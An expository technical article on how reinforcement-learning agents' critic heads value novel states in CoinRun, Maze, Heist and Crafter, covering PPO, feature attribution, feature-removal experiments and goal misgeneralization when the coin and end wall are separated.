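# Value-function representations in reinforcement-learning agents facing novel states

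## Value functions, value heads and kinds of novel state

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives numerical rewards, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent to earn more reward. Many agents contain a neural network with two outputs. One picks the next action, and the other estimates how much reward is still to come from the present situation. This estimate, a single number, is the agent's valuation of the situation.

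Once training ends and the weights are fixed, the network assigns a value to every input it can take, including inputs unlike any in training. For example, it returns a value for a scene with a coin in a place where no coin appeared during training. In that sense, the weights already determine how the agent values situations it has never met. It is much less clear whether a researcher can predict that value from features already found inside the network, without running the network on the new scene. The answer depends on how the network computes the value and on what is new about the scene.

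### Four games

Most of the evidence comes from small agents in four games. Three of them, CoinRun, Maze and Heist, belong to Procgen, a suite of 16 games that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. A Procgen game builds each level at random, and the agent receives each frame as a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels.

In CoinRun, a platform game, the agent starts at the far left and has to get past saws, pacing enemies and chasms to reach a coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward and is worth 10. In Maze, a mouse looks for the only piece of cheese in a maze of between 3 by 3 and 25 by 25 squares. Reaching the cheese gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode (one run of the game). In Heist, the agent has to steal a gem that lies behind coloured locks in a maze, and must first pick up the matching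 keys, which then appear in the top right corner of the screen. The maximum reward is also 10.

*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, with a new world for every episode. The agent sees an area of the map 9 squares wide and 7 high, along with its inventory and its levels of health, food, water and rest. It receives a reward of 1 the first time it completes each of 22 achievements in an episode, which range from collecting wood to mining a diamond. It also receives −0.1 for each health point lost and +0.1 for each one regained. Many achievements depend on earlier ones. For example, mining a diamond requires an iron pickaxe, which requires wood, coal, iron, a table and a furnace. The episode ends when health reaches zero, when the agent falls into lava, or after 10,000 steps, and there is no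 separate penalty for dying.

### What a value function measures

A state is the situation the agent is in, and an observation is what the network receives of it. The two can differ a good deal: a Crafter observation leaves out most of the map. A policy is the rule that gives each action a probability in each state. The return is the sum of future rewards, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ (gamma) per step. The value function gives the expected return from a state if the agent goes on acting by its present policy:

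V(s) = E[ R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … ]

Here s is the current state, R₁ and R₂ are the rewards on the next two steps, and E averages over all randomness, including the agent's random choices of action.

Suppose an agent is certain to reach a coin 200 steps away that gives a reward of 10, and γ is 0.999, the usual setting for Procgen. The value of the state is then 10 × 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 8.2. If the agent dies on the way one time in ten, the value falls to about 7.4. If its policy never takes it to the coin, the value is zero, however close the coin is. The value therefore depends on both the state and the policy. Only the coin gives a reward in CoinRun, so in *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), an analysis of a CoinRun agent, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues interpret the value as a discounted probability that the agent will finish the level.

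The choice of γ strongly affects how much distant rewards count. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) trained a Crafter agent with γ = 0.99. At that setting, the coin 200 steps off would be worth only 1.3. Rewards lose half their weight every 69 steps, compared with every 693 steps at γ = 0.999, so the Crafter agent's values mostly reflect rewards in the near future.

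It is usually impossible to compute the value function exactly, so the network learns an approximation, which is the output of the critic or value head. Much of the literature uses "value function" for both. Zhao (2025) distinguishes them in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, where the value is the expected return and the value estimate is a learned estimator's approximation of it. The distinction matters in novel states. Running an agent many times from an unfamiliar situation and averaging the returns gives the true value of that situation under the agent's policy. The critic's estimate may be far from that average, so predicting the critic's output is a separate task from predicting the agent's actual return.

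### How PPO trains the critic and the actor

Most of these agents learn through Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a training algorithm that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) described in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO is an actor-critic method, in which an actor (the policy head) gives the action probabilities and a critic predicts the return. Training repeats the following round.

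1. Many copies of the agent play side by side for a fixed number of steps. In the Procgen setup of Cobbe and colleagues, 256 copies play 256 steps each, so a round yields 65,536 steps, and the full 200 million steps of training take about 3,000 rounds.
2. The algorithm works out an advantage for every action taken, meaning how far the action beat the critic's prediction.
3. It adjusts the actor so that actions with a positive advantage become likelier and actions with a negative one less likely.
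4. It adjusts the critic to shrink the squared error (V(s) − target)², where the target comes from the rewards that actually followed, with the critic's own estimate standing in for whatever lies beyond the recorded stretch.

Training adjusts the actor and critic together over a few passes through the same data. The agent then plays again with its new weights.

The critic influences behaviour through the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. The simplest estimate of the advantage uses one step of play and is δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), where r is the reward just received and s′ is the next state. Suppose the critic assigns a value of 8.2 to a CoinRun state, the agent jumps over an enemy, and the critic assigns 8.5 to the next state. With γ = 0.999 and no reward for the jump, δ is 0.999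 × 8.5 − 8.2, or about 0.29, so the jump becomes more likely in similar states.

A one-step estimate relies entirely on the critic to account for later rewards, so the critic's errors pass directly into the policy. Adding up all the rewards until the episode ends avoids this, but the sum is noisy because it mixes the effect of one jump with chance in everything after it. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) combines the two approaches by adding up the δ of the present step and all later steps, shrinking each later term by a further factor γλ. Setting λ to 0 leaves only the one-step estimate, while setting it to 1 uses the full observed return. The Procgen agents use 0.95 and the Crafter agent 0.8.

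PPO adds a clipped objective that discourages large changes to the actor. At the common clipping setting of 0.2, the objective offers no gain from pushing the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one above 1.2 for a good action or below 0.8 for a bad one. Without clipping, several passes over the same data can ruin a policy.

The critic matters during training because its errors can disrupt the policy. *Online Dense Reinforcement Learning with Planning-Grounding Agent for UI Navigation* (2026), on agents that operate live iOS apps, explains that when an untrained value head is attached, the advantages mostly reflect the critic's errors, and the policy undergoes large, disruptive updates. The paper's remedy is to freeze the policy at first while the critic is trained to fit the observed returns. After training, the critic no longer has this influence, because a PPO agent does not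 use it to choose actions.

Squared error pulls the critic's output towards the average return over states that the network represents similarly, so the critic can base its estimates on any feature that regularly accompanies reward. Training corrects these estimates only in states the agent visited. In novel states, the critic's output depends on weights that were fitted to other states.

### The value head

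In the usual architecture the actor and critic share most of the network. A common trunk turns the image into a list of features, and two small heads read that list. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), whose agents in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* return throughout this subject, put both heads on one convolutional trunk. The CoinRun network in *Understanding RL Vision* is the most concrete case. Its trunk has five convolutional layers, which scan the image for local patterns, and two dense layers, the last of which puts out 512 numbers. A final layer of ten units reads those 512 numbers. Nine units give the preferences among the game's nine actions, and the tenth gives the value:

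V(x) = w·f(x) + b

Here x is the observation, f(x) the list of 512 features, w a list of 512 fixed weights, and b a constant. The value is the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight, plus b. The layer that produces the features replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature can only raise the value if its weight is positive and only lower it if its weight is negative. When the observation changes from x to x′, the value changes by exactly w·(f(x′) − f(x)).

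Anyone who has f(x′) can compute the value with simple arithmetic, but obtaining f(x′) means running the new image through all of the network except its last layer, which hardly counts as predicting the value. A real forecast would start from features that a person can recognise and reason about in advance, such as a channel that responds to coins (a channel is one grid of activations in a convolutional layer, with one number per image region). In the CoinRun network, the recognisable features are in the third convolutional layer, well before f(x), and the layers in between combine them nonlinearly. A forecast from these features can therefore only be approximate, and its accuracy has to be tested empirically.

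Training also leaves the weights partly undetermined. *Understanding RL Vision* gives a toy example. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every CoinRun level, so suppose the value should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. One network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, while another could add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both would give the same values on training levels. But a coin without a wall would raise the value by 1 point in the first network and 3 in the second, and a wall without a coin would raise it by 1 point in the first and lower it by 1 in the second.

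When the actor and critic share a trunk, PPO trains them on a single objective that combines the actor's term with the critic's squared error, weighted by a coefficient (0.5 in the Crafter agent). Both heads therefore shape the trunk's features, and the trunk may contain a feature that the actor uses but the value head almost ignores, so finding a coin detector there does not establish that coins raise the value.

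### What can be new about a state

Strictly, a novel state is one outside the training distribution, the range of states that training could have produced. People also use the term more loosely for several situations that call for different expectations.

The mildest kind of novel state is a new layout of familiar objects. A new Procgen level is unseen but still within the training distribution, because it comes from the same generator as the training levels. Even so, Cobbe and colleagues, who trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, found that the agents badly overfitted the small sets in almost every game. Closing the performance gap between training levels and unseen ones took as many as 10,000 training levels. If an agent struggles with new layouts, researchers can learn little from it about how it values a misplaced coin.

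Another kind of novel state puts familiar objects in a new place or combination. Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents with the coin always against the wall at the right-hand end, then placed it at random. They also trained agents in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner, then moved it to random positions. Their game Keys and Chests, adapted from Heist, rewards agents only for opening chests. The training mazes have twice as many chests as keys and the test mazes have twice as many keys as chests, so only the proportions change. Naderi and colleagues edit Crafter states directly, by taking the iron pickaxe away from an agent that is facing a diamond or by giving a scene from early in an episode the inventory of a late one. Some of these edited states could occur in ordinary play and others hardly could, so they fall both inside and outside the training distribution.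 In all these cases the network has had reason to form features for every element, but how it combines them is an open question.

An agent cannot have formed a feature specifically for an object it has never seen, but the object may still activate features that formed for something else. Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then tested it with a yellow gem and a red line, each of which shares one property with the original target.

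A further kind of novel state is an input unlike any in training. The CoinRun network returns a value for any list of 12,288 numbers (64 × 64 pixels in three colours), and nearly all such lists look like static. Hilton and colleagues suspect that the network identifies objects by small configurations of pixels, shortcuts that work on game images and behave unpredictably elsewhere, so value heads can go badly wrong on these inputs. Inputs can also differ from training in smaller ways. The original CoinRun shows the agent's velocity as two shaded squares in the top left corner of the image, and the Procgen version does not. A network trained on the original and tested on the Procgen version therefore receives images without the squares that were in every training image.

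Finally, a researcher can edit the activations directly. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) worked on a layer about halfway through one of the maze agents, which has 32,768 activations (128 channels of 16 by 16). In one experiment they set a single activation to +5.5. In others they added a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers such as the difference between the activations with and without cheese in the maze. The later layers then receive a pattern that perhaps no image could produce, and the researchers point out that nothing in training prepared the network to behave coherently under it. Such an edit is therefore good evidence about what the later layers do with a signal, but weaker evidence about any state the agent could actually meet.

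### Goal misgeneralization

An agent may earn little reward in a novel state because it has lost its skills and gets stuck or dies. It may instead keep its skills but use them to pursue something other than the rewarded goal, which Langosco and colleagues call goal misgeneralization.

Their formal definition compares two explanations of an agent's path. The first treats the agent as goal-directed. It considers many possible reward functions, each of which makes paths that score well under it more probable. The second treats the agent as a device with no goal, only a fixed rule for reacting to observations, and considers many such rules. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new environment is low and the goal-directed explanation, on average, gives its paths the higher probability. They tested this on constructed paths in a 20-by-20 grid. For paths that reliably lead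 to the goal's former location, the probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999. It was 0.07 for paths that imitate an agent which has memorised one route and wanders at random when it starts anywhere else. The calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments, so for the Procgen games they inferred the likely goal from the agents' behaviour.

They name two necessary conditions for the failure. Training must be varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills, and there must be a proxy, something that correlated with reward in training but not afterwards. They expect agents to learn a proxy when it is easier to learn than the real goal, either because simpler features identify it or because it comes up more often. The definition covers only the agent's path and its reward, not the value head, so a critic and an actor trained on the same levels could, in principle, learn different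 proxies.

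## How a CoinRun agent builds its value estimate from objects on the screen

Hilton and colleagues looked inside their CoinRun agent to find out which features its critic relies on. They traced its value estimates to coins, buzzsaws and enemies in the image, then checked their account by deleting some of these features from the network.

### The network and its layer of objects

The agent trained with PPO for about 2 billion steps, ten times the usual length for Procgen agents, and ended up failing about 1 level in 200. It has no memory, so each decision and value estimate is based on a single image. Shaded squares in the corner of the image show its velocity, but it can't account for objects that are hidden from view. In one failure, a moving enemy briefly covered a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air. The agent drifted too far to the right, and when the buzzsaw reappeared, it was too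 late to avoid it.

Hilton and colleagues report the value, the discounted probability of finishing the level, as a percentage. The same value can result from distance or danger. For example, an agent that is certain to reach the coin in 51 steps has a value of 95%, and so does an agent right beside the coin that has a 5% chance of dying first.

The researchers designed the network to be easy to analyse. They started from IMPALA, an established architecture with 12 convolutional layers, and cut these to five. This seemed to be their most important change, because the features that identify objects were then concentrated in the third layer instead of spread over several. The third layer has 32 channels on a grid of 32 by 32 positions, or 32,768 activations. The filter sizes imply that each activation depends on a patch of 24 by 24 pixels, so it can register an object and its surroundings but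 not the whole screen.

The later layers weigh the objects against each other, but the researchers had much less success interpreting these layers, whose features seemed to combine objects in ways that were hard to decipher. The layers before the third seemed mostly to hold memorised colour patterns. The analysis therefore starts with the objects that can be identified halfway through the network and measures how each one affects the value, without explaining the computation in between.

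### Dividing the value among the activations

The method splits the network at the third layer. A(x) stands for the layer's activations on image x, and F for everything the network does after that layer to produce the value, so that

V(x) = F(A(x))

A simple way to give each activation its share is to multiply it by the gradient of F, which measures how fast the value changes as that activation grows. But the gradient at the present activations may differ a lot from the gradient when they were smaller. Integrated gradients, the method Hilton and colleagues chose, deals with this by scaling all the activations up together from zero to their actual level and averaging the gradient along the way. With a = A(x), the attribution of activation i is

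aᵢ × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂aᵢ(αa) dα

where α runs from 0 (every activation off) to 1 (the real activations). By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the attributions of all the activations add up to exactly V(x) − F(0). The baseline F(0) is the value that the later layers return when the whole third layer is at zero. Hilton and colleagues chose zero as the starting point because F(0) was of the same order as the agent's average value. They describe positive attribution as good news and negative attribution as bad news.

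An invented example with two activations shows how this works. Suppose c responds to coins, s responds to buzzsaws, and the later layers compute

F(c, s) = 0.80 + 0.10c − 0.05s − 0.02cs

The last term makes each buzzsaw lower the value more when a coin is in view. An image with a coin and two buzzsaws (c = 1, s = 2) has a value of 0.80 + 0.10 − 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.76, which is 0.04 below the baseline of 0.80.

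- The gradient for c is 0.10 − 0.02s. Along the line s equals 2α, so the gradient falls from 0.10 to 0.06 and averages 0.08. Multiplied by c = 1, this gives the coin an attribution of +0.08.
- The gradient for s is −0.05 − 0.02c, which goes from −0.05 to −0.07 and averages −0.06. Multiplied by s = 2, this gives the buzzsaw −0.12.

The two add up to −0.04, as they should. The simple method, which uses only the gradients at the end of the line, gives +0.06 and −0.14. These add up to −0.08, twice the real difference. (In practice, Hilton and colleagues approximate the integral with ten values of α from 0.1 to 1, which in this example would give a total of −0.044.)

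The example also shows why it is hard to predict values from attributions. A coin alone would have an attribution of +0.10, and a buzzsaw with s = 2 alone would have −0.10. These sum to zero, which would leave the value at 0.80 with both objects on the screen. The actual value is 0.76, because the interaction term applies only when both are present. An attribution is exact for one image, but it carries over to another only to the extent that the features act independently.

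### From channels to coins and buzzsaws

A list of 32,768 attributions is too long to be useful to a reader, so Hilton and colleagues compressed it with non-negative matrix factorization (NMF). When applied to activations, NMF takes a table with a row for every position in every sampled image and a column for each of the 32 channels. It finds a small number of patterns, each a list of 32 numbers, that can be added in varying amounts to approximate every row. *FACE* (2025), a paper on explaining image classifiers, writes this as A ≈ UWᵀ, where A is the table, W holds the patterns and U holds the amounts. No number in U or W may be negative, so one pattern cannot cancel another, and each tends to match something that is actually present.

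Hilton and colleagues got better results by factorizing the value attributions instead of the activations. A channel can respond strongly to something that has no effect on the value, such as a piece of background, and attributions leave such channels out. Attributions can be negative, which NMF does not allow, so they separated the positive and negative parts and stacked them as extra rows. They sampled a few thousand images at long intervals from the agent's play. The resulting patterns were nearly "one-hot", each consisting almost entirely of a single channel, so the procedure in effect selected the channels that mattered most to the value. With a similar aim, *FACE* adds a term to the factorization that ties the patterns to a classifier's predictions.

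The researchers named each pattern by collecting the image patches that activated it most strongly and looking at what they had in common. When they factored the activations into four patterns, the labels were "buzzsaw obstacle", "coin", "enemy moving left" and "agent or enemy moving right". Factoring them into 16 patterns gave a more mixed list, with several kinds of wall and platform edge and one pattern for "buzzsaw obstacle or platform".

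The labels are less exact than they look. Hilton pointed out in a comment on *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021) that the patches show only the most extreme cases. Every patch for "buzzsaw obstacle or platform" contained a buzzsaw, but during play the feature often responded to platforms without one.

When the researchers looked for the coin feature's strongest response at each screen position separately, they found that it also responds to the velocity square in the top left corner when the square is white, which means that the agent is running right at full speed. Almost nothing else in the left half of the screen produced a strong response, because coins never appear there. The agent is always in the centre of the image, and the coin is at the right-hand end of the level. The label "coin" is therefore based only on coins to the right of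 the agent, and it is a guess that the feature would respond in the same way to a coin on the left.

Hilton and colleagues also tried to visualize the network's features directly, by starting from random noise and adjusting an image until it strongly activated a chosen channel. This method works well on classifiers trained on photographs, but on the CoinRun network it produced shapeless clouds of colour. None of their remedies helped, including retraining the agent on randomly generated sprites and on noisy images. They therefore relied on images of ordinary play to learn about each feature.

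### What raises and lowers the value

The attributions mostly have the expected sign, with coins raising the value and enemies and buzzsaws lowering it. They are also very concentrated. In one image, with the channels reduced to four patterns, the ten strongest of some 4,000 combinations of position and pattern accounted for more than 80% of the total absolute attribution. This is encouraging for a forecaster, since a handful of objects seems to account for most of the difference from the baseline. However, the researchers picked that image by hand and give no average.

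"Understanding RL Vision" found the critic's mistakes by searching for moments when the advantage estimate was unusually high or low, meaning that play had gone much better or worse than the critic predicted. In a couple of cases, a feature had responded to an object that was not there.

In one case, the value jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step when the coin feature responded to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall. For an agent certain to succeed, moving the coin from 51 steps away to 20 would produce the same change. In the other case, the value dropped from 94% to 85% for one step when the buzzsaw feature responded to the agent itself, which in this level was a grey-blue figure, crouching against a mottled background. An extra risk of death of about one in ten would produce the same drop. A real buzzsaw was also in view, but most of the effect came from the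 feature's response to the agent. Neither error lasted long enough to affect what the agent did.

These mistakes show that a forecast has to get two things right: which shapes will activate a feature, and how the feature will then affect the value. Once the background shape had activated the coin feature, the value moved in the direction expected from the feature's label, but hardly anyone would have predicted that this shape would activate it. Hilton drew the same distinction in the comment on jbkjr and Langosco's post, noting that a coin's attribution can fall in an unfamiliar setting because the lower part of the network detects the coin less strongly or because the upper part gives the detected coin less weight. Attributions computed on ordinary levels provide some information about the weight, but much less about which new shapes will activate the feature.

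### Deleting a feature from the network

An attribution can look sensible without describing what the network actually relies on. To test theirs, Hilton and colleagues edited the weights. A feature corresponds to a direction v among the 32 channels, and they changed the next layer's weights so that it ignores whatever part of the activations lies along v:

a′ = a − (a·v / v·v) v

Because each pattern was nearly a single channel, removing it amounts to disconnecting that channel. The researchers made one agent without the buzzsaw feature and another without the feature for enemies moving left. Each agent played 10,000 levels, and the table shows the percentage of levels it failed, broken down by what killed it. The last row shows the original agent in a version of the game with invisible buzzsaws.

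| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, buzzsaws invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the buzzsaw feature made deaths by buzzsaw about 34 times as common and left other causes of death almost unchanged. Removing the feature for left-moving enemies had a nearly as specific effect. Deaths from right-moving enemies also rose, but enemies can change direction, so the agent may have failed to avoid an enemy while it was moving left and hit it after it turned. Such targeted effects are hard to explain unless the feature labels are broadly correct.

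In the last row, removing the buzzsaw feature did only about 39% as much damage as making buzzsaws invisible. Repeating the procedure raised this to around 50% at most before the agent's other abilities suffered. If the feature were the agent's only means of detecting buzzsaws, removing it should have been as harmful as making them invisible. The network must therefore have other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the analysis missed, and a forecast that uses only the named feature would miss them too.

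The test also measures deaths, which depend on the actor. Because the researchers selected the features for their effect on the value, the result is good evidence that the actor and critic use the same object detectors. The test does not check the size of any value attribution. That would require comparing the critic's output on the same images before and after the edit, and the published results give only failure rates.

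### Unusual frames

Hilton and colleagues advise some care in interpreting the attributions, partly because the sign is sometimes wrong. In the image with the concentrated attributions, the buzzsaw feature had a positive attribution at one position and a negative one right next to it. Their best guess is that when objects regularly appear together in training, like the coin and the end wall, the network can divide the credit between them in odd ways.

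The other reason, which bears more directly on novel states, is that the attributions become strange when something unusual drives the network to an extreme output. In the frame with the false buzzsaw, most features had both large positive and large negative attributions. The researchers have no good explanation for the conflicting signs, but suggest that the features may be interacting in more complicated ways than usual. In such frames, a significant part of the attribution often also lay outside the named patterns, and the researchers display this part separately as a "residual". The residual is easier to explain. NMF gives every frame equal weight, so a few odd frames among thousands have little influence on which patterns it finds.

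All of these frames came from ordinary CoinRun levels. A state from outside the training distribution seems more likely to produce such effects, since the patterns were fitted without it and it may combine features in ways that training never did. If so, forecasts based on named features will tend to be least accurate in the states where people most want them. The evidence for this is thin because it comes from a few frames and doesn't include a measurement of how the residual grows as states become less familiar. A large residual could still serve as a warning that the named features do not account for a state's value. But computing the residual requires running the network on that state, so it can only show that a forecast is unreliable after the fact.

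### Choosing the baseline and the path

Some of the strangeness may come from the attribution method rather than the network. Integrated gradients depends on a starting point and a route from there to the actual activations. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) separates the effects of these two choices. The starting point determines the total the attributions must explain. The route cannot change this total and can only move credit between features where those features interact.

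Both effects show up in the coin-and-buzzsaw example. If c rises to 1 before s starts to rise, the coin contributes +0.10 and the buzzsaw −0.14, compared with +0.08 and −0.12 on the straight line. The sum is −0.04 either way. If the straight line instead starts from a state with a weak buzzsaw signal and no coin (c = 0, s = 1), whose value is 0.75, the same image's value of 0.76 is 0.01 higher than the starting value, and the buzzsaw's contribution shrinks from −0.12 to −0.06. Both answers are valid because they compare the image with different starting states.

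One drawback of starting from zero is that a feature whose activation is zero always gets zero attribution, because the formula multiplies by the activation. Kavak and Wachinger describe the same problem for photographs, where black pixels get no attribution if the starting point is a black image. In CoinRun, this means a missing coin can never get negative attribution. If the end wall comes into view without a coin and the value is lower as a result, the attributions will assign the difference to whatever features are active. Anyone who uses them to study levels with displaced coins has to allow for this.

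Researchers disagree about whether replacing the straight line with another route improves the explanations. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) gives an example with a small classifier and two inputs, where the straight line runs mostly through regions in which the output changes steeply, and credit goes to the wrong input. The paper proposes a curved route that adapts to the gradients. Kavak and Wachinger tested curved routes produced by image-generating models, using three datasets and two image classifiers. Straightening these routes while keeping the same endpoints left the explanations as good or made them better. Averaging over straight lines from many random-noise images helped most, ranking first among 15 methods on seven of nine measures and second on the other two.

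That result is a reason to work on the baseline before the path, but averaging over noise images does not transfer directly to a game-playing agent, because the CoinRun network behaves unpredictably on such images. A closer equivalent would be to average over baselines taken from ordinary play, so that each attribution compares the present state with typical ones and an absent coin could count against a state.

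### Attributing a prediction and attributing a return

Other work replaces integrated gradients with Shapley values, a game theory rule for dividing a joint result among the players. A feature's share is the average change in the output when that feature becomes known, taken over all combinations of other features that might already be known. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) applies Shapley values to agents and distinguishes the estimated return from the actual return.

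Its example is a self-driving vehicle that passes two junctions, each with a sign giving a direction and a distance. The reward is −1 for every move and +10 for reaching the goal, so the expected return is 8 at the first junction and 9 at the second. If the vehicle doesn't read the sign, its best estimate is the average, 8.5. When the method attributes the estimated return at the first junction, the direction and the distance get −0.25 each, because either is enough to tell that the vehicle is at the first junction, where the return is lower. When the method attributes the actual return, both get zero there, because both turnings lead to the goal in the same number of moves. At the second junction, where a wrong turn ends the trip, they get +2.5 each.

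An object in CoinRun can raise or lower the critic's value estimate whether or not the object itself helps or harms the agent. For example, a wall that signals the end of the level can raise the estimate without helping the agent.

Computing Shapley values requires deciding what the critic would predict if part of the state were unknown. The framework averages the critic's estimates over states that the agent visits and that match the known part. Filling in the unknown part with values drawn separately from other states can create combinations that do not exist, and according to the paper, the resulting changes in output cannot be interpreted. However, averaging over visited states is a problem for novel states, because if the agent never visits a state with the coin in a certain place, there are no matching estimates to average.

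The number of feature combinations doubles with every additional feature, so Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train a network to predict the attributions faster. They prove that the ideal result of this training is exact, but only for states that the policy visits with a probability above zero, so the faster method has the same gap for states the policy never visits.

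Choosing a different attribution formula cannot settle whether an attribution describes how the network actually works. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, point out that a deep network has no known mechanism to check an attribution against, so an explanation can be plausible and confidently stated but wrong. They cite Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2020), who tested popular explanations of Atari agents by changing the game, for example by mirroring the wall of bricks in Breakout, and found that the results often did not support the explanations. Maier and colleagues rebuilt the Atari console as a program through which gradients can flow, so that researchers can test attribution methods on a complex system whose every step is known. Their demonstration traces joystick input to the screen and does not involve a critic.

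The most direct way to check an attribution for a critic is to change one object, leave the rest of the scene alone, and see whether the value changes as the attribution implies. Atrey and colleagues used this check, and Naderi and colleagues do the same in Crafter by altering single parts of the observation. In CoinRun, the obvious change is to move the coin away from the wall.

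## What the critic values when the coin and the end wall are separated

An agent trained on ordinary CoinRun levels never sees the coin and the end wall apart, but its critic still returns a value when only one of them is present. That value depends partly on how training happened to divide credit for the reward between the two objects.

### Why training leaves the answer open

In the toy example by Hilton and colleagues, any split of 2 percentage points of credit between the coin and the wall fits the training levels equally well. The network could also raise the value by 2 points as soon as it detects either object, with no further rise for the other. The table compares these solutions with one that gives the wall most of the credit.

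| How the network computes the rise | Coin and wall | Wall alone | Coin alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal credit | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| Coin +3, wall −1 | +2 | −1 | +3 |
| Most of the credit to the wall | +2 | +1.8 | +0.2 |
| Either object is enough | +2 | +2 | +2 |

Only the "coin and wall" case occurs in training, so the critic's squared error is the same for every row and cannot determine which solution the network learns. That can instead depend on how training adjusts the weights.

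A small calculation shows how. Suppose the value head is linear, its weights start at zero, and the features have fixed strengths when their objects are in view: 1 for the coin and 3 for the wall. The rise in value at the end of the level is then

V = 1 × w_coin + 3 × w_wall

and training reduces (V − 2)². The gradient of this error is 2(V − 2) × 1 for the coin's weight and 2(V − 2) × 3 for the wall's, so every update changes the wall's weight three times as much. Starting from zero, the weights stay in the ratio 1 to 3 until V reaches 2, which happens at w_coin = 0.2 and w_wall = 0.6. The coin then contributes 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 points and the wall 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 points.

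A stronger feature's weight grows faster, and each unit of that weight adds more to the value, so the features share credit in proportion to the squares of their strengths, here 1 to 9. This is called the minimum-norm solution because its weights have the smallest sum of squares of any pair that fits the data (0.40, compared with 1.11 for equal credit).

The learned weights also depend on the starting weights. If both features have a strength of 1 and the weights start at 2 and −2, training adds 1 to each and stops at 3 and −1. Two agents trained on identical levels could therefore assign different values to a lone wall only because they started from different random weights.

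The strengths in this illustration are invented, and in a real network the features change during training and the layers after them are nonlinear. Still, the calculation suggests that a feature with a stronger signal gets a disproportionate share of the credit. A long wall covers much more of the screen than a coin, so it may well have the stronger signal.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that a similar rule describes which objects maze agents choose. They trained 298 PPO agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents were trained a second time with a different target, and some trained with a distractor object in the maze. They then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

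Their model gives every object a score, which is the sum of a score for its colour and one for its shape, and simulates how training on a target changes these scores. Without a distractor, the simulated training makes the smallest change to the model's weights that brings the target's score up to a fixed level, just as in the coin-and-wall calculation. The fitted strengths imply that an agent trained on red crosses gives about 67% of the credit to the shape and 33% to the colour. For black crosses the split is about 87% to 13%, since black, which is also the colour of the maze walls, is the weakest feature. (These percentages assume that all scores start at zero, whereas the fitted model starts them slightly below.)

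The model correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of the pairs that were not close to a tie. That figure comes from the agents used to fit the model, but its error barely rose when Brown and Young held out a quarter of the training histories.

The rule also implies that early learning can block later learning. If one feature already accounts for most of the target's score, little is left for a new feature to gain. Brown and Young observed this in their two-stage agents, which valued a new feature much less when the second target shared its other feature with the first. By analogy, a critic that learned about the end wall first might never assign much value to the coin. The effect of order was modest, though, since a version of the model that left it out fitted almost as well. The scores also describe agents' choices, so they are only indirect evidence about a value head.

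### The critic's output with and without a coin

Langosco and colleagues tested the critic of an agent that had trained for 200 million steps on CoinRun levels with the coin at the end. They compared the critic's average output on 950 images from different stages of the levels, some with a coin in view and some without. The value was much higher at the end of the level than anywhere else, and a visible coin made no statistically significant difference at any stage.

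The solution in the table that gives the wall most of the credit fits the observed values most closely. If the coin were worth +3 and the wall −1, the value at the end would have dropped sharply without the coin. If either object were enough for a high value, the coin would make no difference at the end, as observed. But it should also have raised the value earlier in the level as much as the wall does, and it did not.

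An average can hide a small effect, or one that is positive in some images and negative in others. The comparison also does not show that the critic responds to the wall rather than to some other sign that the level is ending. To find out which parts of the image mattered, the researchers computed the gradient of the value with respect to every pixel. The maps highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin.

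The maps are weaker evidence than the averages, because a gradient measures the effect of slightly changing a pixel's colour, which may differ from the effect of removing the object. The gradients' signs were also hard to interpret, since buzzsaws sometimes appeared to raise the value, so the researchers used only the gradients' size. They concluded that the wall seemed more important than the coin, but that the coin might still matter somewhat. Better evidence of the wall's importance comes from a test in which the agent could walk through the end wall. The value peaked just before the agent reached it.

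The critic is clearly wrong at the end of the level. When the agent stands at the wall with the coin somewhere behind it, the critic's output is high even though almost no reward will follow. The critic's lack of response to a coin halfway through the level is not necessarily an error, because values depend on the policy, and a coin that the agent is going to run past should add little.

The result seems to conflict with the analysis by Hilton and colleagues, in which coins raised the value. They studied a different agent, with a smaller network and ten times as much training, so the two critics may have divided the value differently between the coin and the wall. Both findings could also be true of a single network, because attribution and removal measure different things.

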